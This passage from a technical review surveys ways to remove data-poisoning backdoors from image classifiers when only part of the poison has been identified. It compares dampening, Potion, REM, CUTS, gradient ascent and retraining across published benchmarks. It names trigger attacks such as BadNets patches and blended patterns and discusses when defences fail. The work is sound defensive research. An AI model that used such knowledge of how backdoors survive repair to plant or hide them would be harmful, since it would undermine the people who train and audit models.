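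The plots fit their explanation, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Goel and colleagues do not state which dataset the plots come from. On CIFAR-10, swapping half the labels of two classes affects 10% of the training set, ten times as much as the trigger attack in the main experiments, and that alone lowers the highest possible ratio. But on CIFAR-100, each manipulation affected 1% of the data and dampening still worked only on the trigger, so the amount of bad data can't be the main reason dampening failed on the swapped labels.

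The ratios near 800 exceed the per-sample limit, which is 100 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 500 even at 0.2%. So the program probably averages gradients within batches before squaring them to compute importance, although an unusual flagged set could also produce a few such values. Averaging would hide part of the confusion, because cats labelled "dog" and dogs labelled "cat" often push the same weight in opposite directions.

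Another possible reason for the failure is that the network hasn't learned a correct rule for telling cats from dogs. In a patch attack, the network can still recognise a patched dog after dampening weakens its response to the patch, because it has learned from clean dogs. When half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat", the labels don't show which answer is right, and shrinking weights cannot supply that information. But Goel and colleagues also tried swapping only a quarter of the cat and dog labels, so that correct labels outnumbered false ones by three to one, and dampening still brought no improvement. This makes their own explanation more convincing.

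In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues tested the successor method from *Potion* on the patch trigger, interclass confusion and random label errors. With a small network on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 89.9% before repair to 53.1% after it, mainly because of damage on the two tasks without a trigger. Their explanation, similar to that of Goel and colleagues, is that random label errors have nothing in common, so the network is unlikely to store them in the same few places.

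REM itself does not depend on the bad data being concentrated in a few weights. It creates a separate place for them and then removes it:

1. Add new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. Unlearn the flagged samples in the original part, using a more stable relative of gradient ascent.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data. Every flagged sample uses the same randomly chosen subset of the new neurons, and every other sample uses its own random subset.
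4. Remove the new neurons.

The shared subset is meant to learn what the flagged samples have in common, so that the original part does not relearn it from the bad samples that were missed. In the same tests, REM reached an average clean accuracy of 90.5% and classified 81.2% of the manipulated training images correctly, compared with 49.4% for the successor to dampening. However, REM needs further training and a larger network during the repair.

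### Where the backdoor is stored

Dampening can disable a BadNets backdoor by shrinking a limited set of weights, but those weights may not store the whole backdoor. They might only carry the signal from the patch to other parts of the network, which dampening could leave unchanged. A single white patch with a single false label is also the kind of trigger most likely to have weights used only for it.

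Other backdoors seem to share more of the network with ordinary classification. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studied clean-label backdoors in spiking neural networks, which process information as brief pulses. Pruning the neurons that were least active on clean data did not reliably weaken the attack when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by at most four percentage points. The paper attributes this to the trigger using neurons that are also used for ordinary classification. The pruning did not compare clean samples with poisoned ones, so dampening might find some weights that it missed. But weights that matter about equally to poisoned and clean samples have ratios near 1, and dampening leaves them unchanged.

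Even within language models, some backdoors are more localised than others. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed attention heads, layers or individual weights to see whether backdoors disappeared before general ability did. The clearest evidence of localisation was for a backdoor that suppresses refusals. A backdoor that changes sentiment was at least as widely distributed as general ability, and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. None of the pruning methods selected weights by their sensitivity to poisoned samples, so these results are better evidence of how backdoors are stored than of whether dampening would work.

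*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a method closer to dampening, for models that detect attacks in network traffic. The method compares neuron activity on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger, then ranks the neurons by their contribution to the attack success rate. It sets the neurons' weights to zero in rounds, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the attack success rate after each round. Once the rate falls below a chosen limit, it stops and fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean data.

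With this procedure, the developer can measure directly when to stop, but only if they know the trigger well enough to add it to new inputs. A white patch is easy to copy from flagged images, but a faint pattern may not be. The method also removes whole neurons, which is less selective than dampening weights. In experiments on removing unwanted capabilities rather than backdoors, the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* found that removing individual weights by importance worked much better than removing neurons. The same may be true for a backdoor if it shares neurons with ordinary classification but uses different weights within them.

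Developers without flagged samples can still edit weights, but they need another source of information about the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) constructs possible triggers from clean data and learns which parts of the network to prune in response. It reports better results than earlier pruning methods and particular success at restoring the correct answers. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that backdoored models end training at a point where the loss rises sharply if the weights change. It uses Fisher information to retrain them towards a flatter region instead of shrinking selected weights.

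## Choosing how strongly to dampen when the flagged set is incomplete

Dampening shrinks every weight whose importance ratio exceeds the threshold α. If the threshold is too high, the backdoor survives, and if it is too low, the network loses weights it needs. The range of thresholds that works varies by task. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, made a ResNet-18 forget the rocket images in CIFAR-100 and found that thresholds from about 10 to 80 worked. In a version of the dataset that puts the same images in a broader vehicle class, the range was about 5 to 25.

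A developer handling a privacy request can try several thresholds and keep the one that gives low accuracy on the flagged samples and high accuracy on the other training data. This doesn't work when the developer has found only some of the poisoned samples.

### Why accuracy on the remaining data is misleading

In the running example, the 49,950 unflagged images include 450 missed poisoned ones. Suppose the backdoored network predicts every training label, including the false ones. A perfect repair would make it classify the 450 missed images by their content. If the attacker picked images at random, about 45 of them are airplanes, as labeled. The other 405 or so would count as errors because their labels are false, so accuracy on the unflagged images would fall from 100% to 99.2%.

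A network that keeps its backdoor but misclassifies 405 more clean images shows exactly the same drop. A settings search cannot distinguish the two cases, and it favours thresholds that leave the backdoor in place because those produce no drop. The misleading part of the drop grows with the number of poisoned images the developer missed. If the attacker poisoned 5,000 images and the developer flagged 500, a perfect repair lowers accuracy on the unflagged images by about eight percentage points.

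Other errors in the training labels have a similar effect. Mozafari and colleagues studied a different weight-editing method on data with 10% random label errors. As the edit grew stronger, the predicted class of some supposedly clean images changed earlier than that of others. Many of the images that changed first were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual.

A developer with a trusted set of clean images could measure the damage directly. The methods below are for developers who have no such set.

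### Setting the threshold from the number of flagged samples

The adaptive dampening of Schoepf and colleagues avoids a search. It was designed for data-entry errors, and it sets α so that the method selects a certain share of the weights:

α = the p-th percentile of the importance ratios

p = 100 − log(1 + 100 × flagged samples ÷ all training samples)

If p is 99.3, the method dampens the 0.7% of weights with the highest ratios. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar samples share weights, so that forgetting ten times as many samples requires changing fewer than ten times as many weights. The other setting, λ, stays at 1 because only a value of 0, which deletes the selected weights, clearly reduced accuracy.

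The formula works only if the flagged set is complete. With all 500 poisoned images flagged, the share is 1% and the natural logarithm gives p = 99.31, which selects about 76,000 weights to dampen in a network of 11 million. With 50 flagged, it selects about 10,500, a seventh as many, even though the same weights carry the backdoor. With a single flagged image, it would select about 220.

### A less error-prone measure of importance

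*Potion*, published in 2024 in the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, changes both the measure of importance and the way the threshold is chosen. The measure, which Schoepf and colleagues call XLF, is:

importance = average over the samples of |gradient of ‖f(x)‖ with respect to the weight|

Here f(x) is the network's list of class scores for image x, and ‖f(x)‖ is the l2 norm of that list, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For scores of 3, 4 and 0, the norm is 5. A weight is important if a small change in it would noticeably change the norm.

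XLF builds on *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), which introduced a way to forget images without needing their labels. It replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the squared norm of the network's output, ‖f(x)‖². When dampening was used to remove the lamp, mushroom, rocket or sea class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, both the loss-based and loss-free versions reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points higher with the loss-free version than with the loss-based one.

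Leaving out the loss also helps with poisoned images that the network has learned thoroughly, because the gradient of the output norm doesn't vanish once the network is confident of a label. However, the norm doesn't measure which class scores rise or fall, so a weight that raises the score for "airplane" and lowers the score for "dog" could leave the norm unchanged and look unimportant.

Schoepf and colleagues dropped the squaring because it magnifies the selection errors that arise when a weight's importance on all the data is close to zero. Suppose a weight has a typical gradient of 0.03 on the flagged images and 0.01 on all the data, a ratio of 3. If the second number is wrongly estimated as 0.003, the ratio rises to 10 without squaring and to 100 with it. At λ = 1, dampening then shrinks the weight by 90% without squaring and by 99% with it.

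Squared gradients also give unusual samples more influence. If 49 flagged images have a gradient of 0.1 for some weight and one has a gradient of 2, the unusual image raises the average squared gradient ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09, but raises the average unsquared gradient by only 38%, from 0.1 to 0.138. This extra influence matters most when the flagged set is small.

The loss-free version squares the norm rather than the gradient, so its weakness is slightly different. By the chain rule,

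gradient of ‖f(x)‖² = 2 × ‖f(x)‖ × gradient of ‖f(x)‖

Each sample therefore counts in proportion to the size of its output. If the trigger doubles the size of the network's outputs, every importance ratio roughly doubles, and dampening shrinks each selected weight to half the value it would otherwise have. XLF removes this effect of output size.

### Lowering the threshold until the flagged samples change class

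To choose the threshold, Potion uses a search called poison trigger neutralisation, which ignores accuracy on the unflagged data and tracks only the flagged samples:

1. Compute the importance of every weight on the flagged set and on all the training data.
2. Start with a high threshold, so that the method dampens very few weights.
3. Measure the dampened network's accuracy on the flagged samples, counting the attacker's false labels as correct.
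4. If this accuracy is still above a share ρ (rho) of its starting value, lower the threshold and dampen more weights.
5. Stop at the first threshold that brings the accuracy down to that share.

Schoepf and colleagues set ρ to 20%, so if the backdoored network classifies all 50 flagged images as airplanes, the search stops once ten or fewer are still classified that way. In an invented run, dampening 0.01% of the weights leaves 50 images classified as airplanes, 0.02% leaves 49, 0.04% leaves 38 and 0.08% leaves six, so the search stops at 0.08%. Six is close to the five real airplanes one would expect among 50 randomly chosen images. The missed poisoned images change class at about the same time, which lowers accuracy on the unflagged data, but the search doesn't use that accuracy.

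Starting with a high threshold limits the damage, because the search keeps the mildest dampening that passes the test. Foster and colleagues' results for forgetting rockets show why this can work well. The table lists their thresholds from high to low.

| Threshold α | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| No dampening | 80.90% | 76.27% |
| 50 | 71.88% | 76.32% |
| 25 | 0% | 76.10% |
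| 10 | 0% | 75.67% |
| 5 | 0% | 74.72% |
| 1 | 0% | 16.87% |

With ρ at 20%, the search would stop when accuracy on rockets fell below about 16%. It would reject a value of 50 and accept 25, which would reduce accuracy on the other classes by less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who started at 1 would also see complete forgetting, but the network would be ruined. The table covers forgetting a whole class, so it does not prove that backdoors behave the same way.

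The search adds little computation because the importances stay the same throughout, and each new threshold requires only dampening the weights and classifying the flagged images. A developer can also test several thresholds in parallel. As in plain dampening, computing the importances on the full training set takes the most computation.

Anyone reimplementing Potion should follow the prose description rather than the printed formulas. The percentile formula inverts the importance ratio used in the rule for selecting weights, and its starting factor makes the first step stronger, although a cautious search should begin with a weak one. The pseudocode omits ρ.

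### Results on the white-patch attack

Schoepf and colleagues tested Potion on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger WideResNet-28x10 trained on CIFAR-100. They used the white-patch attack of Goel and colleagues with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, and gave the methods between 10% and 100% of them. Their main measure, poison healed, is how often the repaired network classifies poisoned images correctly, relative to a network retrained without any of the poison. The table gives averages over the experiments.

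| Method | Poison healed | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the flagged images | 40.68% | not applicable |
| Plain dampening | 83.41% | 5.68 |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 |

Potion removed more of the backdoor and did about a quarter as much damage. The combination matters because a method could easily reduce the damage by dampening less. The average for retraining overstates how well it works when some poison is missed, because it includes the experiments in which the developer had found all the poison, where retraining scores 100% by definition.

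Schoepf and colleagues also combined the search with each of the three importance measures.

| Importance measure | Threshold | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | Plain dampening | 5.68 |
| Fisher information | Potion's search | 3.76 |
| Squared output norm | Potion's search | 2.62 |
| Unsquared output norm (XLF) | Potion's search | 1.41 |

The search alone saved 1.92 percentage points. Replacing the loss with the squared output norm saved another 1.14, and removing the square saved 1.21 more. Together, these two changes to the importance measure saved slightly more than the search, at least when the steps were added in this order.

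In the hardest test, the developer had found only one poisoned image. Potion healed 68.01% of the poison on average, with a standard deviation of 14.61. Plain dampening healed 18.24%, the same as leaving the network alone. That score is above zero presumably because a backdoored network still classifies some poisoned images correctly, such as real airplanes.

The stopping rule may explain why Potion does not do better with one image. Accuracy on a single sample can only be 100% or 0%, so the search stops as soon as that image changes class, even if the trigger still works on many others. The result then depends on how strongly the trigger affects that image, which would also explain the wide variation. A developer who recognises the trigger could avoid this by adding it to other images and including them in the search.

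### When the stopping rule can fail

The search assumes that accuracy on the flagged samples falls steadily as the threshold falls. Each lower threshold shrinks the same weights as before and some new ones, so the change to the network grows steadily, but accuracy may not fall steadily. For example, a newly dampened weight might have been suppressing the trigger's effect, so that dampening it makes the backdoor stronger again. The search would then stop at a temporary dip or continue longer than necessary. In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues say that forgetting tends to happen suddenly rather than gradually, and that the exact stopping value therefore matters little. They use the same rule to stop the first part of REM's repair, and recommend a stopping value above random chance but below the network's normal accuracy.

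That recommendation matters for tasks with few classes. If the attacker picks images at random from equally large classes, the share that belongs to the target class is one divided by the number of classes. A correctly repaired network still assigns those images to the target class. With ten classes, this leaves about 10% of the flagged images with the attacker's label, which is below the 20% limit. With four classes it leaves 25%, so the search would continue past a successful repair and damage the network. With 100 classes it leaves only 1%, so the search could stop while nearly a fifth of the flagged images still trigger the backdoor. A sudden drop in accuracy makes stopping too early less likely, but a developer with many classes could choose a lower ρ.

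The flagged samples must also have false labels. In a clean-label attack, they are real airplanes with the label "airplane". A well-repaired network should still classify most of them correctly, so the search would stop only after the network had lost much of its ability to recognise airplanes. Clean images flagged by mistake cause a similar problem. If they make up more than a fifth of the flagged set and the repaired network classifies them correctly, accuracy on the flagged set never drops to 20%.

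A developer who can reproduce the trigger can avoid both problems by adding it to images from other classes and measuring how many of them the network assigns to the target class. A white patch is easy to reproduce, but a faint pattern spread over the whole image is much harder.

### Higher poisoning rates and larger models

The main benchmark used two convolutional networks, a fixed patch as the trigger and at most 2% poisoned data. Schoepf and colleagues also tested Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, and tried a sine-wave trigger and a patch that changes position. In the later REM experiments, Potion ran out of memory when applied to a Vision Transformer on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor.

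Mozafari and colleagues independently tested Potion at higher poisoning rates. They used a white patch to poison the training data of CLIP's image model, a Vision Transformer. They assumed that the developer no longer had the training data, so the flagged set consisted of other images with the patch added. Each cell gives clean accuracy after the repair, followed by the attack success rate.

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
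|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.4% / 0.9% | 87.8% / 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% / 0.5% | 73.5% / 0.7% |
| 20% | 10.4% / 0.4% | 49.4% / 1.2% |

The attack success rate is about 1% or lower throughout, but at the two higher rates the CIFAR-10 model is no better than random guessing. A model that classified every image as a frog would have an attack success rate of zero and also satisfy Potion's stopping rule. Low accuracy on the flagged samples therefore doesn't show whether the model has been repaired or ruined.

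The collapse fits the limit on importance ratios described in the previous section. That limit also applies to XLF because the limit depends only on averages. For a weight used only for the trigger, it falls from 50 at a poisoning rate of 2% to 5 at a rate of 20%. At high rates, the search therefore has to dampen many ordinary weights too before the flagged images change class. The limit does not explain why the collapse was milder on CIFAR-100 at the same rates. The test also differs from Potion's intended use, in which the flagged images come from the training set.

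Mozafari and colleagues' own method, CUTS, uses a similar stopping rule with a different edit:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored model briefly on images with the trigger and the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor.
2. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The difference gives a direction in which the backdoor grows.
3. Move the original weights in the opposite direction by a multiple of that difference. Try multiples from 0.05 to 4 and keep the smallest one that reduces the attack success rate on the triggered images to 1%.

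A model's score is its clean accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered inputs that it does not assign to the target class. Across the six cases in the table, the average score was 90.3 for CUTS, 54.5 for Potion, and 94.5 for a model trained only on clean data. Both methods stop at the mildest edit that suppresses the trigger, so the difference probably comes mostly from the edits themselves. Unlike dampening, CUTS does not have to find weights that serve the trigger and little else, which gets harder as the poisoning rate rises.

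## How removal depends on the share of poison found

Gradient ascent and dampening can remove a backdoor when most of the poisoned samples are unidentified, but retraining usually cannot. Goel and colleagues measured this difference in their benchmark for corrective unlearning, which tracks how well a repair works as more of the poison is identified.

### The corrective unlearning benchmark

They used the white-patch attack on two datasets, training a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a much larger WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100. In each case they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%. Each repair method then received between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, in steps of ten percentage points. These images were a random sample of the poison, with no clean images among them. The benchmark covers five methods:

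- Retraining trains a new network from scratch on the unflagged images.
- Fine-tuning continues to train the poisoned network on the unflagged images for 1,000 steps, a quarter of the original training on CIFAR-10.
- Bad teacher trains the network to copy an untrained network on the flagged images and the original network on the rest.
- SCRUB alternates between pushing the network's answers on the flagged images away from the original network's answers and training it on the rest.
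- Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most to the flagged images.

Goel and colleagues compare methods by corrected accuracy on test images with the patch. One way to summarize a method is by the fraction of poisoned samples that must be found for it to reach, for example, 90% of the corrected accuracy of a network trained without poison.

Retraining gave the highest corrected accuracy when the developer had found all the poison. When the developer had found less than 80% of it, retraining gave no improvement over the backdoored network. Bad teacher (which trains the network to give random answers on the flagged images), fine-tuning and SCRUB also did poorly. Dampening restored corrected accuracy when the developer had found only 10% of the poison, or 50 images.

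The table gives the average change in clean accuracy across all identified fractions, in percentage points, and the average time each method took.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | 10.5 |
| Bad teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | 33.2 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | 16.9 |
| Dampening | −8.94 | −3.25 | 1.8 |

Dampening was the only method that reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it left the network at about 82%, down from 90.5%, and the drop was much the same whatever share of the poison had been found. The results for dampening are the best of 50 combinations of settings at each share, and most combinations did worse. Potion, the later method described above, made the drop in accuracy considerably smaller.

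### Why retraining needs nearly all the poison

Retraining fails because the network can relearn the backdoor from the missed images. With 500 poisoned images, finding 80% leaves 100, or 0.2% of the remaining training data. Goel and colleagues also ran the benchmark with 100 poisoned images in total and saw similar trends, so 100 images are enough to create this backdoor.

What matters for retraining is therefore the number of poisoned images the developer has missed, not the share. If the attack fails when at most m poisoned images remain, the developer needs

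identified fraction ≥ 1 − m ÷ all poisoned images

For m = 50, the table shows how much of the poison the developer has to find before retraining works, and how many poisoned images remain if they find 80%.

| Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Fraction needed if m = 50 | Missed images when 80% are found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.2%) | 50% | 20 |
| 500 (1%) | 90% | 100 |
| 1,000 (2%) | 95% | 200 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 99% | 1,000 |

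Goel and colleagues state that the benchmark's 80% threshold applies only to poisoning rates of 1% and 2%. At these rates, retraining fails even when up to 80% of the poisoned images have been found, which leaves at least 100 in the training set.

The value of m also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-100, *Δ-Influence* needed 350 poisoned images for BadNets but only 125 for the faint frequency-based trigger. It found that retraining could remove BadNets with some poison still in the data, but could remove the frequency-based attack only if nearly all the poison had been found. In one BadNets test on ImageNette, the developer had found 97.2% of 858 poisoned images. Retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack success rate to 1.6%, although about 24 poisoned images remained.

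### Ten alternatives to gradient ascent

Li and colleagues saw the same failure in 2021 when they compared anti-backdoor learning with ten other ways of using the flagged samples. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and used their own method to flag either 20% or 1% of the training images. The table shows the attack success rate after each repair.

| Method | What it does | 20% flagged | 1% flagged |
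|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Adds random noise to the flagged images | 57.5% | 100% |
| Gradient noise | Adds noise where the gradient is largest | 47.7% | 100% |
| Label shuffling | Exchanges labels among the flagged images | 30.2% | 99.98% |
| Random labels | Gives each flagged image a random label | 75.1% | 99.9% |
| Label smoothing | Makes the flagged labels less certain | 99.8% | 100% |
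| Self-learning | Relabels the flagged images with a network trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | Continues training on the rest | 99.1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Does the same but changes only the last layer | 22.3% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning an ImageNet model | Adapts a network trained on other images to the rest | 12.2% | 100% |
| Retraining | Trains a new network on the rest | 11.2% | 100% |
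| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the flagged images | 3.0% | 3.0% |

With 1% of the training images flagged, all ten alternatives left the backdoor essentially intact. The flagged set held 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned images remained unflagged, far more than the attack needs. In Li and colleagues' tests, BadNets succeeded 99.5% of the time with only 500 poisoned images. With 20% flagged, the set held 10,000 images and could have included all 5,000 poisoned ones. Retraining then brought the attack's success rate down to 11.2%, so the flagged set must have included well over 90% of the poisoned images.

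The gradient ascent result in the 20% column is doubtful. Its attack success rate and clean accuracy are identical in both comparisons, to two decimal places, and match those of the main experiment, which flagged 1%. Li and colleagues probably reused that result. In a separate test, they found that flagging more images lowered the attack success rate further but also reduced clean accuracy. Ascent with 20% flagged would therefore probably have removed the backdoor too, but with lower clean accuracy than the comparison suggests.

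Several of the alternatives do use the flagged images but still fail with 1% flagged. Label shuffling swaps labels within the flagged set, which changes nothing if every flagged image is poisoned, because all the labels are "airplane". Random labelling gives about 450 patched images other labels but leaves 4,550 labelled "airplane", so a network that fits these data should still give "airplane" a probability of about 91% when the patch is present. Self-learning trains a network on the unflagged images and uses it to correct the flagged labels. That network learns the backdoor from the missed poison, so it labels patched dogs as airplanes again.

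### Missed samples and found samples

These results suggest that a method that relearns from the unflagged data needs nearly all the poison to be found, because any it misses goes back into training, while a method that acts against the flagged samples needs only enough of them to change the weights that the missed samples also use. Dampening never trains on the missed samples. Anti-backdoor learning does, but its gradient ascent on the flagged images comes last and gives each of them far more weight.

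Whether retraining removes the backdoor depends mainly on how many poisoned samples were missed, not on the fraction found. For ascent and dampening, the number found probably matters more than the fraction, provided the found samples resemble the rest. In a training set of 50,000 images, finding 10% of the poisoned samples gives 50 images to work with at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 500 at a rate of 10%.

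SCRUB looks like an exception, since it acts against the flagged images and still did poorly on CIFAR-10. Its schedule may explain part of this. In the benchmark, SCRUB pushed the network away from the original answers only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. The other 800 steps were about eight passes over the unflagged data, including the missed poison. SCRUB also trains the network to match the original network on the missed poison, which the original network classifies as airplanes.

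But this can't be the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues also tested the methods on PCam, a medical dataset for classifying tissue images by whether they contain cancer. SCRUB did well there even when little of the poison had been found, while retraining, fine-tuning and bad teacher again failed until the developer had found most of it. Goel and colleagues had predicted SCRUB's success because, with only two classes, rejecting the false label leaves the correct one.

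With ten classes, a network can stop labeling a patched image "airplane" and still label it wrongly. Corrected accuracy counts that label as an error, but attack success rate doesn't count it as a successful attack. SCRUB may therefore have removed some of the backdoor on CIFAR-10 despite its poor results, and gradient ascent may have left the network mislabeling patched images despite its 3% attack success rate in Li and colleagues' comparison.

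For the same reason, these two papers cannot be used to rank ascent against dampening. They use different measures and different poisoning rates, 10% in one and 1% in the other. At the same identified fraction, the higher rate leaves ten times as many missed images, which makes retraining look worse. It also gives ascent ten times as many images to work with and lowers the importance ratios on which dampening depends. A fair comparison has to test both methods on the same poisoned networks.

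### Ascent and dampening on the same networks

*Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024), a master's thesis at Cambridge, compares retraining, gradient ascent as in anti-backdoor learning, dampening, and the unlearning and relearning steps of D-BR on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It covers four attacks and poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. Two of the attacks blend a faint pattern into the whole image, one changes the image's frequencies, and one adds a translucent 8×8-pixel patch.

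Aramandla simulated the flagging. The flagged set was always as large as the set of poisoned images, with clean images in place of any poisoned ones that weren't flagged. At an "identification rate" of 80% and a poisoning rate of 10%, for instance, the flagged set contained 4,000 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones. The identified fraction and the flagging precision therefore fall together, so the results don't show the effect of each separately.

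The table shows the attack success rate after repair, averaged over the four attacks. Each cell gives the result at a 1% poisoning rate, then at 10%. Without repair, the average was 99% at both rates.

| Identification rate | Retraining | D-BR steps | Gradient ascent | Dampening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% / 7% | 21% / 3% | 5% / 2% | 10% / 9% |
| 80% | 51% / 72% | 87% / 97% | 64% / 3% | 32% / 13% |
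| 50% | 82% / 94% | 93% / 98% | 82% / 2% | 47% / 54% |
| 20% | 91% / 97% | 92% / 98% | 93% / 51% | 47% / 55% |

As the earlier results predict, retraining did worse with 1,000 missed images than with 100 at the same identification rate of 80%. The thesis gives no error margins, so small differences mean little. At a poisoning rate of 1%, retraining left attack success rates of 8% to 15% even when no poison remained.

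D-BR did worst, and the thesis attributes this to the clean images in the flagged set. Another possible cause is that the relearning data included the poisoned images that detection missed. Each round of D-BR ends with relearning, so every round would then have restored the backdoor. The original method avoids this by setting uncertain images aside.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. This table shows the attack success rates at an identification rate of 20%.

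| Attack | Ascent, 1% poisoned | Dampening, 1% poisoned | Ascent, 10% poisoned | Dampening, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, noise-like signal | 82% | 8% | 2% | 17% |
| Blend, checkerboard | 99.9% | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| Frequency | 91% | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Patch | 98% | 99.6% | 98% | 4% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, dampening removed both blended patterns and ascent removed no backdoors. At 10%, each method succeeded or nearly succeeded against two attacks, but not the same two. The thesis concludes that ascent works at an identification rate of 20% when the poisoning rate is 10%, but this held for only two of the four attacks.

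Aramandla suggests that ascent fails at the lower poisoning rate because about 100 poisoned images are too few to learn from. The small number of steps may matter as much. If ascent used the same batch size as training, 128 images, one pass would take four steps over a flagged set of 500 and 40 over a set of 5,000. Ascent also starts slowly on a well-learned backdoor, as the gradients show. The thesis offers some support for the role of step count. For one attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, ascent eventually reached similar attack success rates with low and high identification rates, but needed more epochs with the low one.

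However, more steps can also lower clean accuracy. In three of the 16 ascent runs at a poisoning rate of 10%, it fell below 80%, in one case to 53.8%. These three runs used identification rates of 50% and 80%. For the same attacks, ascent preserved accuracy better at an identification rate of 20%. This irregular pattern suggests that ascent is hard to stop at the right moment.

Dampening worked on the checkerboard pattern at the lower poisoning rate and failed at the higher one, which fits the limit on importance ratios. On the patch, it failed at the lower rate and worked at the higher one, which the limit can't explain. The patch result also conflicts with the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, where dampening removed a patch at a poisoning rate of 1% with only 10% of the poison found. The two patches differ in size and opacity, and only the thesis mixed clean images into the flagged set.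 Aramandla also found that dampening needed different settings for each case, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures.

### When the developer has found nearly all the poison

The ranking of the repair methods reverses when a detector finds almost all of the poison. Li, Li and colleagues applied the corrective unlearning benchmark's five repair methods to the sets flagged by Δ-Influence. For the two attacks with a trigger, these sets contained at least 97% of the poison, but most of the flagged images were clean. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell to 5% or less.

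Retraining removed the attacks with no significant loss of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning did about as well with much less computation, and on ImageNette it preserved accuracy better than retraining. SCRUB and dampening also removed the attacks but reduced clean accuracy, and bad teacher failed to remove them. Li, Li and colleagues therefore recommend retraining or fine-tuning for flagged sets of this kind.

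For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the set of images flagged as poisoned missed only about four poisoned images but included about 2,300 clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images loses less than 5% of the clean data and leaves too few poisoned images for the model to relearn the backdoor. SCRUB and dampening, however, treat all 2,300 clean images as poisoned.

The success of fine-tuning is surprising because it failed in the comparison by Li and colleagues, where it left an attack success rate of 99.1% with 20% of the data flagged. Retraining on the same unflagged data lowered the rate to 11.2%, so missed poison cannot account for the difference. Training on clean images without the patch does not penalize a network for responding to the patch. Fine-tuning may need large steps to disturb the backdoor, and the version in the benchmark code repeats the original training procedure,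 including its step size. A developer who fine-tunes with smaller steps could easily leave the backdoor in place.

Witches' Brew, the attack without a fixed trigger, remains an exception because some of its samples matter far more than others. The results on CIFAR-100 matched the earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Removing the 62.4% of the poison that Δ-Influence found stopped the attack, while removing the other 37.6% left its success rate at 100%.

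### Newer methods for small flagged sets

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to let the network relearn from the unflagged data without restoring the backdoor. REM, the 2025 method described earlier, uses removable neurons for this. The aim is to combine the accuracy of further training with dampening's tolerance for missed samples.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes RELOAD, a method that does not need the flagged samples themselves. The developer stores the gradient of the loss on the full training set when training ends. Because the total loss is a sum over samples, subtraction then gives the gradient for the flagged samples:

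gradient on flagged samples = gradient on all samples − gradient on unflagged samples

RELOAD proceeds in three stages:

1. Take one step of gradient ascent with this gradient.
2. For each weight, divide the size of the gradient on the flagged samples by its size on all samples. Reset the weights with the lowest ratios to random starting values.
3. Fine-tune the network on the unflagged samples until the loss stops falling.

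Stage 2 chooses weights in almost the reverse way to dampening, which shrinks the weights with the highest importance for the flagged samples. RELOAD treats a small gradient as a sign that training has already fitted a weight closely to those samples. The two measures are not direct opposites because RELOAD sums the gradients over samples, so positive and negative values cancel, while dampening squares the gradients to prevent this.

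The paper reports that RELOAD achieves corrective unlearning with only 10% of the corrupted data identified. This is hard to explain for a patch backdoor, because resetting weights leaves the missed images in the data, and stage 3 would then fine-tune on them (450 images in the running example). In the benchmark by Goel and colleagues, training on such data preserved the backdoor. The result may depend on the type of corruption or on how long fine-tuning lasts. A developer should test for the backdoor after stage 3 rather than before it.

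### When a few samples are enough to find the rest

Another approach uses the flagged samples to search for the missed ones, so that retraining is possible again. Goel and colleagues point out that this turns unlearning into a statistical problem. Even a developer with unlimited computing power could lack the information to tell which samples are poisoned.

They name three factors that decide whether the search can succeed: the number of flagged samples, the number of values that describe each sample, and the complexity of the rule that separates bad samples from good ones. For example, suppose the developer knows that the trigger consists of three white pixels but not where they are. A 32-by-32 image has about 178 million sets of three pixels, and each set gives one candidate rule that flags every image in which those pixels are white. The developer discards every rule that fails on any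 of the n flagged images.

If a rule misses a share ε (epsilon) of the poison, it fits one random poisoned image with probability 1 − ε, and all n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that at least one rule this bad survives is therefore no more than
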